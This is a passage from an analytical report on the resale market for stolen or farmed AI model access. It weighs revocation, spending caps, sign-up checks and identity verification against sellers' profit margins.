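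The wholesale side of the booter market may offer a better target. Some booters sold attacks to other booters through an API, much as relays sell access to smaller resellers. After police seized the domains, these automated requests kept arriving at the police page, and 97% of them were meant for ten suppliers. They fell from about 1,400 sessions a day to fewer than 300 within a week. The drop shows how quickly most of the resellers' customers or software stopped trying, but not how much capacity the market lost.

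If AI relays depend on a few large account pools in the same way, closing one pool would interrupt many resellers at once. The evidence on shared caches suggests that such dependence exists but does not show how common it is. Police also have to identify a relay's supplier, whom customers and even small resellers may not know.

Comparison sites are more like the forums that police have closed. A major booter directory shut itself down soon after the December 2022 seizures, which left people who knew no other booter with fewer ways to find one. Only a quarter of the internet addresses used to visit the seized booters had been used to visit more than one of them. German police seized a popular DDoS review platform in November 2024 and arrested two people.

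Closing the directories that rank relays by price and uptime might similarly make it harder for customers to switch to another relay. But the sites would be easy to copy, and one that only lists prices may not be illegal. Many customers also hear about sellers from colleagues or on Taobao, and those channels would remain open.

Foreign sellers can also move beyond the reach of American domain companies. The share of seized booter domains registered in the United States fell from 88% in December 2022 to 69% in May 2023, though the May group had only 13 domains, so the fall may be partly chance. Chinese relays can use Chinese registrars and hosts from the start, while those that sell to Europeans and Americans by card have more connections that Western authorities could cut.

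A decoy relay would be the closest imitation of Bayonet. Customers would have reason to fear that any new service might belong to the police or a provider, and that its operator could read everything they sent. Vu and colleagues note that such operations raise questions about entrapment and unintended harm. A decoy relay would also raise a privacy question, because the people running it would collect source code, passwords and private documents from customers whose only offence was breaking a provider's terms.

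## Detecting and revoking credentials

A relay that loses its web address may still hold hundreds of working accounts. Revocation targets the accounts themselves: the provider or the owner makes a credential stop working, and the reseller has to find another. A stolen credential usually goes through five stages:

1. **Exposure:** the owner publishes a key by accident, or a thief steals it.
2. **First misuse:** a thief tests the credential, then uses it or passes it on.
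3. **Detection:** the owner, the provider or an outside researcher notices.
4. **Revocation:** the provider or the owner disables the credential.
5. **Replacement:** the owner installs a new key, and the reseller looks for another source.

Accounts that resellers open themselves have no exposure stage and no victim, so only the provider can detect and close them.

### Minutes to abuse, years to revocation

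Thieves test leaked keys quickly. When Entro Security deliberately leaked working Amazon keys, the first attempt to use one came after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes in the fastest case.

CyberDesserts (2026), in *Compromised in 90 seconds*, planted decoy Amazon keys on a server that looked like AI infrastructure. In six of seven cases, someone used a key 30 to 105 seconds after reading it, and the seventh took 37 minutes. Seven cases are too few to give a typical time. CyberDesserts started timing when a thief read the key and Entro when it published one, so their results do not conflict. One thief spent six minutes checking the key's access to storage, email and notifications, so the speed is not specific to the trade in AI access.

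Amazon's activity log usually takes 5 to 15 minutes to deliver a record, so owners cannot stop a thief's first test of a stolen key, but that test costs them almost nothing. CyberDesserts concludes from this delay that owners cannot react in time, but they may still be able to prevent most of the heavy use that follows. In a case Wiz followed, the thief waited four days before using a stolen key heavily for 30 hours. If the calls came at a constant rate, revoking the key one hour into that period would have prevented about 97% of them. But Unit 42 has seen attackers add keys to a relay within minutes, so owners cannot rely on a quiet period.

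Owners often leave exposed credentials working for years, and those who do not revoke a leaked credential in the first year seldom do so later. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracks credentials in public code on GitHub. Of those that worked when the company found them in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. The share still working was 66% for credentials found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

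These percentages cover every kind of credential, including database passwords. The figures for AI keys may be better because some providers revoke them automatically. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, but it added many new detectors for AI credentials that year, which probably explains part of the rise. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out, about GitGuardian's earlier figures, that finding a credential does not show that it worked or that anyone abused it. GitGuardian sells software for finding leaks, so it benefits from large totals.

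*Keys on Doormats* (2026), an academic study, found that website owners are also slow to remove exposed credentials. Researchers looked for working credentials in the code that websites send to visitors' browsers. The credentials stayed visible for 12 months on average, and only about 10% disappeared in the first month. The researchers then emailed the people responsible. Within 14 days, the number of visible credentials fell by 50%, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without disabling it, so anyone who had already copied it could keep using it.

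Visible OpenAI keys fell from 153 to 44 in two weeks, the largest percentage drop for any service, but OpenAI customers were among those who often removed a key without revoking it. The researchers sent 9,746 warning emails, and 58% bounced.

Owners have a practical reason to delay revoking a key. A company may have copied it into its build system, several programs and a contractor's settings, so disabling it would break all of them at once. GitGuardian thinks many teams do nothing because that is the choice least likely to cause an outage.

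### Who can act

| Measure | Who must act | Effect on stolen credentials | Effect on accounts the reseller opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning public code | Scanner and provider, or the owner | Catches keys leaked in public | None |
| Detecting unusual use | Owner and provider | Can catch any kind of theft | Only the provider can use it |
| Spending cap | Provider offers it, owner usually sets it | Limits the loss | None if the reseller sets it |
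| Allowed addresses | Owner | Blocks use from elsewhere | None |
| Short-lived tokens | Provider offers them, owner adopts them | Limits how long a copy works | Little, because the reseller can renew them |
| Ending sessions | Provider or owner | Blocks the thief until the next theft | Little, because the reseller can log in again |

Most of these measures protect owners from theft. They do much less against farmed credit and split subscriptions, where the account's owner is the reseller.

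### Scanning public code

GitHub searches public code for text that looks like a credential and reports it to the company that issued it. Anthropic joined the program in August 2024, according to GitHub (2024). According to Anthropic's *API key best practices*, the company automatically deactivates a reported Claude key and emails its owner. This avoids the main weakness of the website study, because Anthropic can disable the key even if the owner never reads the email.

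Google also shuts down many keys it finds on the public web, according to Google employee Logan Kilpatrick, who was replying to zanbezi in the Google developer forum thread *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*. Kilpatrick once published a personal key in Google's documentation by mistake, and Google shut it down within minutes.

GitHub can also stop a developer from uploading a credential it recognises. New providers' keys get past the filters more often because the filters take time to cover them. GitGuardian cites the 113,000 new DeepSeek keys it found in 2025 as an example. Companies can also run their own scanners. The tool described in GitGuardian's *Claude API Key* can disable a leaked key through Anthropic's administration system, but the company must first give the tool an administrator's key, which would be valuable to a thief.

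Public scanning misses most of the places where thieves look. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the private repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitHub also can't report a key that exists only on a developer's laptop and in a thief's files. GitGuardian analysed data that malware had taken from 6,943 computers through infected JavaScript packages and found 33,185 different credentials, at least 3,760 of which still worked.

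### Detecting unusual use

An owner can compare each day's use with the normal pattern. Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) recommends a separate key for each program, so that a sudden increase points to one key and the owner can revoke it without stopping the other programs. Auth0, which sells login software, also warns that slow use of a stolen key may go unnoticed. The few daily calls that Wiz saw before the burst would be hard to spot in a busy company.

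Alerts can arrive too late even when the theft is obvious. The developer zanbezi had set a budget alert at €80 and another for unusual costs. Both went off hours late, when the bill had reached about €28,000. The final bill was over €54,000 because Google's cost reports lagged behind usage. Google at first refused to reduce it, saying the requests had come from the developer's own project. This account comes from a customer's forum post, which is one-sided evidence, but Kilpatrick's reply did not dispute the figures.

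Providers see far more than any single credential owner, including whether hundreds of accounts behave alike. Okta reports that Anthropic built a system to recognise abuse from Asian time zones, then said it would remove the system because it had developed other detection methods. A rule based on time zones risks flagging honest developers in places like Tokyo or Singapore.

Even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than resellers. Suppose resellers control 1,000 of a provider's million accounts. A detector that catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 900 reseller accounts and 4,995 honest ones, so banning every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% and still caught 90% of reseller accounts, it would flag about 100 honest ones.

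The best response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Signing customers out takes a few minutes of their time, but closing a company's account could stop its product. A provider can act on weaker evidence if it starts by signing the customer out, although this does little to stop a reseller who simply logs in again.

### Spending caps

A spending cap stops use of a key when spending reaches a set amount, even if nobody has detected a theft. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers set caps on keys. Google had no hard limit for Gemini developers until 16 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). Kilpatrick later described a default limit of $250 a month for customers on the first paid tier, and Google began asking new customers to pay in advance.

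Google's project caps take effect about ten minutes late, and the customer pays for any extra use (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). In zanbezi's case, spending averaged about €69 a minute, so a ten-minute delay would have added roughly €700 to a $250 cap, for a total far below €54,000.

Large bills continued after Google introduced the caps. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a Brazilian tyre shop reported charges of $7,500 within an hour on 10 June 2026, on an account that normally cost about $44 a month. A low default cap that customers can raise therefore protects them better than an optional one they may never find.

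In July, Willison wrote about the relay market and asked providers for strict caps so that his own programs would stop at a set amount. But under a strict cap, if a thief uses up a shop's monthly allowance in ten minutes, the shop's own AI software stops working until someone raises the limit.

Caps also fail if the thief has taken over an account that can change them. Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* advises owners who find new keys or higher limits to check every account that can create keys or change billing, because a thief who controls such an account could replace a revoked key.

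### Restricting keys and shortening their lives

An owner can restrict a key so that it works only from certain internet addresses. A relay in another country could not use a stolen copy unless the thief sent the requests through the owner's server. This restriction suits software that runs in one place, but not phone apps that send requests directly from customers' devices, which is one reason to route an app's requests through the developer's server.

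Owners can also limit which services a key opens. Many developers had put Google Maps keys in public web pages, where they were supposed to be harmless. When someone later switched on Gemini in the same project, those keys worked for Gemini too. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes nearly 3,000 public keys that had gained this access. Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini on 19 June 2026. Because Google can make this change for everyone, it also covers keys whose owners have forgotten them.

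A short-lived token limits the damage even if nobody notices the theft. The owner's program proves its identity, receives a token that works for perhaps an hour, and requests a new one when it expires. Someone who steals only the token can use it for an hour at most. At the average rate Wiz recorded, that would allow about 27,000 calls instead of 800,000. But a thief who steals the secret the program uses to request tokens can keep getting new ones. Okta recommends short-lived tokens over permanent keys, and sells products that issue them.

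Deleting a permanent key may not stop it immediately. Leon ran ten trials for the security company Aikido and found that deleted keys with access to Gemini kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16 (*Google API keys keep working after you delete them*). One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, because the deletion did not reach all of Google's servers at the same time. Google closed Leon's report without fixing the delay.

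Leon also tested two other kinds of Google credential. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working about a minute after they were revoked, and service-account keys stopped after about five seconds. Google can therefore revoke credentials quickly at its scale. It planned to stop accepting the older keys for Gemini by September 2026.

### Ending stolen sessions

At the end of August 2026, some Claude users learned that Anthropic had signed them out and removed their payment cards. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) reproduces the warning email. A criminal had used common malware to copy login sessions and was using up the victims' allowances. Anthropic told users that the theft probably explained why their limits seemed to refill and then drain while they were not using Claude. It also refunded charges it identified as unauthorised.

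Anthropic had detected the theft itself, which matters because a subscriber may see no unusual charge unless they have agreed to pay for extra use. If they have also switched on automatic top-ups, a thief can trigger repeated purchases, up to any monthly limit the subscriber has set.

Okta's sample of stolen data contained 561 different Anthropic tokens from 404 computers, and 164 of the tokens had not expired when the thieves published the data. An unexpired token may still fail if its owner has logged out, so at most 164 sessions in the sample were open to this kind of theft.

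Signing a victim out does not remove the malware. SOCRadar relays Anthropic's warning that the owner must clean the computer first, or the malware could copy the next session too. Logging out may also leave some tokens working. A victim who blogs as cyborghound cites a report in Anthropic's public issue tracker of Claude tokens that still worked three or four days after the user chose to log out of all sessions. This is one victim's account, and it does not show whether Anthropic's own sign-outs in August also left tokens working.

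A better defence ties each session to one device, so that a copied session fails on any other computer. Chrome 145 for Windows can do this, but each website must also support it. Okta expects wider adoption to make a measurable difference.

### What a faster cut-off costs the seller

In the profit model, revocation lowers V, the face value that customers use before a credential stops working. The size of the reduction depends on how fast the thief was spending.

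| Rate of theft | Use left with a 10-minute cut-off | Use left with a 23-minute cut-off | Use left with a $500 cap enforced 10 minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million in eight hours | $21,000 | $48,000 | $21,300 |
| $100,000 in a day | $700 | $1,600 | $1,200 |

The first row is an extreme case, at about $2,100 a minute. It combines two figures from Google's November report that probably describe different episodes. The second row is better documented. Both rows assume constant spending and immediate detection, so real losses would be higher. A cap enforced at exactly $500 would limit the loss to that amount.

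A stolen key would still be profitable even if it were cut off within ten minutes. If the key costs the seller $8 and supplies $700 of use before it is cut off, the seller breaks even at just over 1 cent per dollar of face value, far below the usual relay price of 14 cents. To raise the break-even price to 14 cents, owners and providers would have to cut the key off after about $60 of use.

Cutting keys off quickly has a much larger effect on how much a relay can sell. On the earlier estimate, one key worth $100,000 could supply Poison Claude for more than two months. If each key supplied only $700 of access, the relay would need about 62 keys every month. Sellers would then compete for working keys, and the price of a key could rise well above $8.

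Subscriptions are more vulnerable to revocation. Suppose a $200 plan allows $2,000 of use a month, spread evenly. An operator who resells it at 14 cents per dollar of use and loses 5% of payments recovers the $200 on about the 23rd day. If the provider closes the account on the tenth day, the operator has to charge 32 cents to break even. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* says, without giving a source, that accounts last one to three months. If so, most of them pay for themselves.

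### Whether bans have hurt the relays

Banning many accounts at once disrupts a relay more than banning the same number over time. In the earlier example, 30 accounts could serve 300 customers. If the relay keeps 50 accounts and a provider closes 40 on the same day, the remaining ten can carry only a third of the traffic.

The relay's profit also depends on how often these waves of account closures come. Suppose each of the 300 customers uses $50 a month and pays 14 cents per dollar of usage. After losing 5% of payments and paying $8 for each $100 account, including refunds, the relay makes about $795 a month. Each wave that closes 40 unused accounts costs it another $240 in replacements, at $6 each. One wave a month would leave a profit of $555, and a wave every week would turn it into a loss. An operator who expected weekly waves could keep fewer accounts in stock, but would then have less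 protection when the next wave came.

Providers therefore have a reason to wait and close linked accounts together. Waiting would harm the owners of stolen keys, whose losses grow by the minute. A provider could revoke stolen credentials immediately and close accounts in groups only when resellers opened them themselves.

The only figures for how enforcement affects relays' income come from the same unsigned essay. It claims that monthly revenue at two large relays fell by 60–80% after Anthropic began checking, in January 2026, that subscription requests came from its own software. The essay names no source, and it says in one place that the fall took a month and in another that it took two weeks. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that banning individual accounts would have the same effect, because the check blocked the use of subscriptions through other software.

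Later evidence contradicts the essay's claim that this kind of subscription resale is "effectively dead". The life-science platform was running on consumer subscriptions within weeks of Anthropic's bans in May. The essay itself reports that a leak in March briefly let relays get around the check.

Advertised prices show no lasting effect either. Qian found in May 2026 that relays still usually charged 1 yuan per dollar of credit, a rate the essay traces to the earliest resellers. But relays could have hidden higher costs by substituting cheaper models, and no published series records prices and sales before and after a wave of bans.

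The best-documented wave of bans is Anthropic's ban on the pool that Alibaba was using, but Anthropic did not publish how much use Alibaba lost before it moved to another pool. Four relays had disappeared by the end of the study by Zhang and colleagues, but the study does not establish whether bans, fraud or competition closed them.

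## Checks at sign-up and limits on credits and flat-rate plans

Besides revoking accounts that resellers already have, providers can make new accounts more expensive for them to open or limit how much usage each one gives them to resell. In the profit model, a check at sign-up raises A, the cost of getting a credential. A smaller credit or a tighter limit lowers V, the face value that customers use before the credential runs out or stops working.

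In the model's example, a seller opens an account to collect $100 of free credit. Opening it costs $6, and refunds and replacements cost another $2, so the seller breaks even at 8.4 cents per dollar of face value. If a new check adds $10 to the cost of opening an account, the break-even price rises to 19 cents. Relays usually charge 14 cents, so the seller would lose $4.70 on each account instead of making $5.30.

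The same $10 affects other sources of access very differently. The costs below are invented, as before, and the row for the paid plan leaves out refunds.

| Source | Use it provides at face value | Break-even price now | After a $10 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed account with $100 of credit | $100 | 8.4 cents | 19 cents |
| Farmed account with $200 of credit | $200 | 4.2 cents | 9.5 cents |
| $200 monthly plan | $2,000 | 10.5 cents | 11.1 cents |
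| Stolen key | $100,000 | Under 0.01 cents | No change |

The check costs the same for every account, so it matters most when each account holds little credit. It doesn't stop key theft, because thieves don't sign up for accounts, and it could make theft more profitable. If farmed credit left the market and the price rose from 14 to 19 cents on the dollar, a thief who sold the whole $100,000 at that price would receive about $18,000 after payment losses instead of $13,300.

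### How many sign-ups are fake

Stripe (2026), which processes payments for many AI companies, estimates that one in six attempted sign-ups at the AI services it handles comes from bad actors. On another page, Stripe attributes a slightly higher share to "multi-account abuse", in which one person opens several accounts. In Stripe's conference session *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, a product manager put the share at 14% of new accounts. The figures are similar, although the first is a share of attempted sign-ups and the last is a share of accounts opened.

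None of them measures resale. Roberts (2026), in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking*, describes the one in six new customers as "token thieves", but a student who opens a second account for another free trial would also count as multi-account abuse. At the other extreme, one user opened more than 86,000 accounts at a single AI company and never made a legitimate payment. Stripe sells Radar, a program that detects such accounts, so it gains from alarming figures.

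Companies also differ widely from the average of one in six. One Stripe customer found that blocking fraudulent accounts raised the share of potential customers who went on to pay from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3. If it lost no paying customers, it blocked about 88 of every 100 sign-ups, though some of those were probably honest people who would never have paid.

Stripe's estimates of how fast abuse is growing are less consistent. Lin and Wang's *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* reports that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, told Every, a technology publication, that abuse had quadrupled in six months, while Stripe's announcement says only that it more than doubled. The periods differ, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

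Okta's technical report says the AI video company received 105,000 automated sign-up attempts between 1 June 2023 and 1 July 2026, or about 93 a day. Kirk puts them in a single month of 2026, or about 3,500 a day. The first date in the technical report is most likely a misprint, since the two sources would agree if it were 1 June 2026. Both count attempts, so the number of accounts actually opened could be far smaller.

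The attempts came from 251 internet addresses, about 420 per address, so limiting sign-ups per address would have stopped most of them. But Okta warns that bot operators increasingly route their traffic through ordinary household connections, which companies can't block without turning away real customers.

### Cards and free trials

Asking for a payment card is the simplest check. Cursor, a programming tool built on AI models, once let people start a trial without one. According to Jacob Witt, a product manager who spoke at the Stripe session, the cost of running models for trial users approached or exceeded the cost for some groups of paying customers. When Cursor began requiring a card, the share of people who went on to pay fell only slightly. It later ended trials, and new users now choose between a $20 plan and a free plan that covers a few requests.

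This is a rare before-and-after account from a company that resellers were exploiting, but Witt gave no figures and was speaking at an event run by Cursor's fraud-detection supplier. Cursor was also well known by then, and an unknown start-up might lose many more customers by asking for a card first.

Abusers moved on to other weaknesses. Cursor didn't charge for requests that ended in an error, which included cancelled requests. Some users let the model do nearly all the work, cancelled at the last moment and kept the code. A long request can cost $100. When Cursor ended the exemption, it got so many complaints on its forum that it almost reversed the decision, but then it concluded that bots had written most of them. More recently, impostors have joined business customers' teams and invited large numbers of bots.

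Stricter card checks also block some honest customers. Some companies responded to trial abuse by blocking virtual cards, whose numbers may work only once or for a day. Sands says that about 15% of legitimate card payments to AI companies on Stripe use such cards. More selective screening makes fewer mistakes but can still flag many legitimate trials. Stripe detects about 155,000 fraudulent trials a day across all industries and says that 95% of the trials its models flag are fraudulent. If so, about 7,750 of the trials flagged each day are legitimate.

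Cards don't guarantee payment either when a provider bills after use. Stripe now offers "streaming payments", which collect payment for each token as the customer uses it, in cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. This would remove unpaid bills as a source of cheap access, but it wouldn't affect free credit or split subscriptions that the seller has paid for in advance.

### Smaller free credits

Providers set the size of free credits, and sellers can't get around a smaller credit with better forgeries. If credit resells for 14 cents per dollar of face value and 5% of payments are lost, a seller who spends $8 per account needs at least $60 of credit in each one to break even. Anthropic's $5 credit for new API accounts is far below that.

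Trials at ordinary AI companies may also be too small for such a seller. Lin and Wang say that Radar blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four fast-growing AI businesses in two months, preventing an estimated $4.4 million in computing costs, or about $8 a trial. If the trials' face value is similar, a reseller would earn little more than a dollar from each, and most would not be worth farming if a check cost a dollar or two to pass.

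Larger credits call for closer review. Anthropic's start-up credits run from $25,000 to $100,000, so a check that adds $10 to a fraudster's costs is trivial by comparison. The provider can afford to have a person examine applications, since spending $100 to review one for $25,000 would add 0.4% to the cost of the offer.

A smaller free credit makes it harder for people to find out whether a model is worth paying for. A provider could instead keep the total and release it in stages, depending on how the account has been used. Farmed accounts would then hold less credit when the provider closed them.

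### Phone verification

Many services text new customers a code to confirm that they have a phone. Evidence on how much this costs account sellers comes from other markets. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Kurt Thomas and colleagues, 2013) followed 27 merchants of fake Twitter accounts for ten months. The accounts cost a few cents each, and Twitter's existing defences against automated registration had little effect on supply or prices.

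The researchers then used what they had learned to identify several million accounts that the merchants had registered, and Twitter disabled 95% of them. When the researchers bought more accounts immediately afterwards, about 90% were already suspended on arrival, compared with 54% two weeks later. Disabling the merchants' existing accounts therefore hurt them far more than the sign-up checks had, but the merchants began to recover within two weeks.

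Phone verification initially raised the price of fake accounts. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examined 300,000 more that Google had disabled for abuse. Merchants avoided the cost of real phones by using free internet phone numbers and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. Account prices fell by 30–40% until Google penalised the phone companies whose numbers appeared most often in abuse. A phone check therefore adds to the price of a fake account only the cost of the cheapest number the provider accepts.

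The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, provides more recent prices for passing a text-message check at more than 500 online platforms. On average, sellers charged about 26 cents with an American number, 8 cents with a Russian one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. The American price would raise the break-even price of the $100 account from 8.4 to 8.7 cents. Even the Japanese price would raise it only to 13.6 cents, still just below what relays charge. A provider that accepted only Japanese numbers would also have few customers.

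Ready-made accounts cost more than the verification text message alone. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a survey of sites that claim to sell accounts, found one site advertising phone-verified email and social media accounts for $2.10 to $40. These are asking prices, and some sellers may never deliver.

Fraudsters can also make phone checks expensive for the company that runs them. In late 2025, Okta investigated groups that created fake accounts to trigger text messages to premium-rate numbers. The company sending the messages paid for each one, and the fraudsters took a share of the revenue. A provider that adds a phone check to discourage fake sign-ups could therefore attract more of them unless it limits how many messages it sends and where.

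### Passkeys

A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key stored on a device, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Okta recommends requiring one at sign-up and says it has not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. It also says passkeys can't be farmed, shared or created in bulk, which would make automated abuse uneconomic.

The absence of passkeys from these campaigns is weak evidence that passkeys would stop them, because fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while most services accept an email address. Passkeys protect customers well against stolen passwords, but they don't limit the number of accounts a person can open. One phone can hold passkeys for many accounts, and some password managers let people share them. A provider would need some other way to tell that 50 accounts belong to one person. Okta, which sells passkey support,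 concedes that requiring passkeys would not stop a determined person from creating an account.

### Limits on flat-rate plans

With a subscription, the seller pays the official price and profits because the plan allows use worth more than that. A provider can narrow this gap without identifying anyone. For example, cutting the allowance of a $200 plan from $2,000 of use at face value to $1,000 would double the seller's break-even price from 10.5 to 21 cents per dollar of use.

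Tighter limits would hurt resellers more than typical subscribers, since a relay tries to use the whole allowance and most people don't. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, citing account sharing and resale among its reasons, and expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of them. Those affected include honest programmers who rely on the tool all day. Resold use at 21 cents on the dollar would still be 79% below the official price, so tighter limits reduce the discount without ending the trade.

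A provider can also control which software may use a plan. Anthropic has done this since January 2026, when it began checking subscription requests. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* says of the relays that depended on subscriptions, "The party stops in a week." This is the most striking claim that any measure has shrunk the trade, but it has no source.

The essay's own figures don't support it. A 60–80% fall in revenue would have left two large relays with 20–40% of their income. Customers may also have moved to other relays, which would reduce the income of those two without reducing resale overall. The check would also not have stopped five strangers from sharing one login through Anthropic's own program.

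According to the essay, Anthropic responded to the March leak, which briefly let operators back in, by charging separately for use through outside software. The essay concludes that operators eventually get around technical barriers but not prices. A separate charge cuts directly into the profit, because the seller's plan no longer covers the use being sold. But Anthropic can charge only for outside use that it recognises, so the charge still depends on detection.

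Prices don't suggest a collapse either. On 28 June 2026, nearly six months after the check began, the ten cheapest relays that Lenhard tracked sold access at 94–98% below the official price, or 2 to 6 cents per dollar of face value. Reselling a $200 plan with $2,000 of use would require 10.5 cents, so those relays probably relied on something cheaper than subscriptions or substituted cheaper models. Their prices are not evidence that subscription resale survived, but they show that buyers could still find cheap access after Anthropic's restrictions. The check may well have ruined some sellers who depended on subscriptions while leaving the wider market intact.

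### Anthropic's ownership rule and identity checks

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 covers the overseas operations of Chinese-owned companies, through which those companies had been able to buy access directly. The rule had little effect on the supply of relays, whose accounts are often in individuals' names, and it probably increased demand for them, since subsidiaries that had been paying Anthropic needed another supplier. The unsigned essay estimates the loss to Anthropic at "low hundreds of millions" of dollars a year, again without a source.

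Ownership is also hard to check at sign-up. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says an organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. These details show that the company exists, but its ultimate owner may be several companies up the ownership chain. MiniMax, for example, set up a relay through a shell company.

In April 2026, Anthropic began identity checks for individuals, with an outside company, Persona, collecting the documents and selfies. Anthropic says the checks apply to "a few use cases", and some customers face them only after something about their account raises concern. Qian reports using Claude from mainland China without being asked to verify their identity.

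A selective check can have only a limited effect on the seller's costs. If it stops a quarter of farmed accounts before anyone uses them, and the seller abandons those, the remaining accounts must also cover the $6 spent on opening each abandoned one. The break-even price then rises from 8.4 to 10.5 cents, which still leaves a profit at the usual price. The check would have to stop about 47% of the accounts to eliminate that profit.

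There is no sign that relay prices rose after April. The usual price that Qian reported in May and the much lower ones that Lenhard found in June both date from after the checks began, and in October IANS cited a report of rapid growth. The checks may still have worked, because prices might have fallen further without them. But if they had cut off a large part of the supply, at least some price increase should have been visible.

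Anthropic's sign-up checks also miss accounts opened with other companies. The relay Poison Claude ran on free credit from Amazon, so a selfie check at Anthropic's sign-up would not have affected it. Every company that sells access to a model would need similar checks, or account farmers would move to the company with the weakest checks.

### The market in borrowed identities

A reseller who meets an identity check can forge a document or pay a real person to pass it. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude's checks have led Chinese sellers to look for real people to act as account holders, and that there is also a trade in synthetic documents. *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (Life.ru, 2026) describes a similar business in Russia, which passes the checks with documents of citizens of other former Soviet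 countries. This evidence is thin and new, since both reports date from late November and Life.ru's source is Baza, a Telegram news channel.

Qian describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people for in-person verification. This account comes partly from informal conversations, but a similar black market formed earlier around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's eyes to confirm that each user was a different person. Iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold on that market for less than $30.

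The lowest quoted price is for passing identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, which must also identify their customers. An article reposted by MEXC, one such exchange, puts the price of passing a full check, with document, face scan and proof of address, at 20 USDT, or about $20. It is unknown whether the same service works against Persona, so $20 is only a guide to what a reseller might pay.

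Even that price would make farming $100 credits unprofitable, because it would raise the seller's costs from $8 to $28 and the break-even price to 29 cents. On the earlier estimate, Poison Claude needed 436 such accounts a month. At $20 each, identities alone would cost $8,720, while its customers would pay between $2,180 and $6,540 for the credit. The same expense would raise the break-even price of a $200 plan only from 10.5 to 11.6 cents. Universal identity checks would therefore push resellers from free credit towards paid subscriptions and stolen accounts. Accounts that had already passed the check would also be more attractive to steal.

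The person whose face was used to open the account bears risks that the reseller and the provider do not, and cannot replace their face as they could a stolen password. Qian warns that someone who has collected a face and a document can reuse them to open fraudulent bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes, and that the person may suffer the legal consequences.

Some people lend their identities knowingly. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in European accounts on platforms that pay people to help train AI models. In one case, a man in Kenya asked a Spanish resident for personal details to open an account he could not otherwise get. That market differs from the resale of model access, but the motive is similar. Companies restrict accounts by country, and people in excluded countries rent identities from people in eligible ones. Anyone who lends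 an identity for a Claude account may be the first person investigators contact if a relay's customer uses the account for fraud.

### What the checks cost other customers

Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. It rejects photocopies, mobile driving licences, student cards and temporary paper documents, so people who have lost a passport or live where identity cards are hard to obtain may fail the check without breaking any rule. The company allows several attempts and lets people contact its staff.

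The checks raised privacy worries from the start. TechRadar reports that some users feared the company would keep their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't use them to train models. These promises limit misuse but not the damage a breach could do, since buyers in the identity trade want databases of faces matched to passports.

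People also give up when sign-up is tedious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Customer Signups Are Now Fraudulent* cites an Okta report in which nearly a quarter of users said they always or often abandoned online purchases because of problems signing up or logging in. That figure covers online shopping in general, and a developer who needs a particular model may be more patient. But the developer may also know that a relay requires no documents, so an identity check can send privacy-minded customers to an operator who can read everything they write.

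People Anthropic excludes by country can't pass the check honestly. Белый (2026), in *Код вне доступа*, reports that Russians are overpaying for accounts that may not work. Tighter checks make it easier for sellers to cheat buyers, who expect accounts to fail and can't tell whether the seller cheated them or the provider closed the account.

Providers also have a financial reason to hesitate. Ведомости's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) estimates that buyers of unofficial access have brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion, and describes middlemen constantly replacing blocked accounts. The upper estimate may be far too high, but part of the trade runs on paid subscriptions. Blocking those subscriptions loses the provider revenue, while closing accounts that use free credit saves it money.

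That difference suggests that a check would do the most good for the least harm if a provider asked for identity documents only from people who want a large free credit. Farmers would have to spend the $20 on accounts that hold only $100, and customers who pay in advance could keep their passports private. Resellers of paid plans would still get through, so the provider would have to limit use to deal with them.

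## Cutting off the sellers' payment channels

Sign-up checks make it more expensive for resellers to get accounts. Payment companies could cut resellers' revenue by refusing to pass on customers' money. In the profit model, this raises f, the share of payments that the seller loses. It also drives away customers who can't or won't pay in another way.

### How buyers pay

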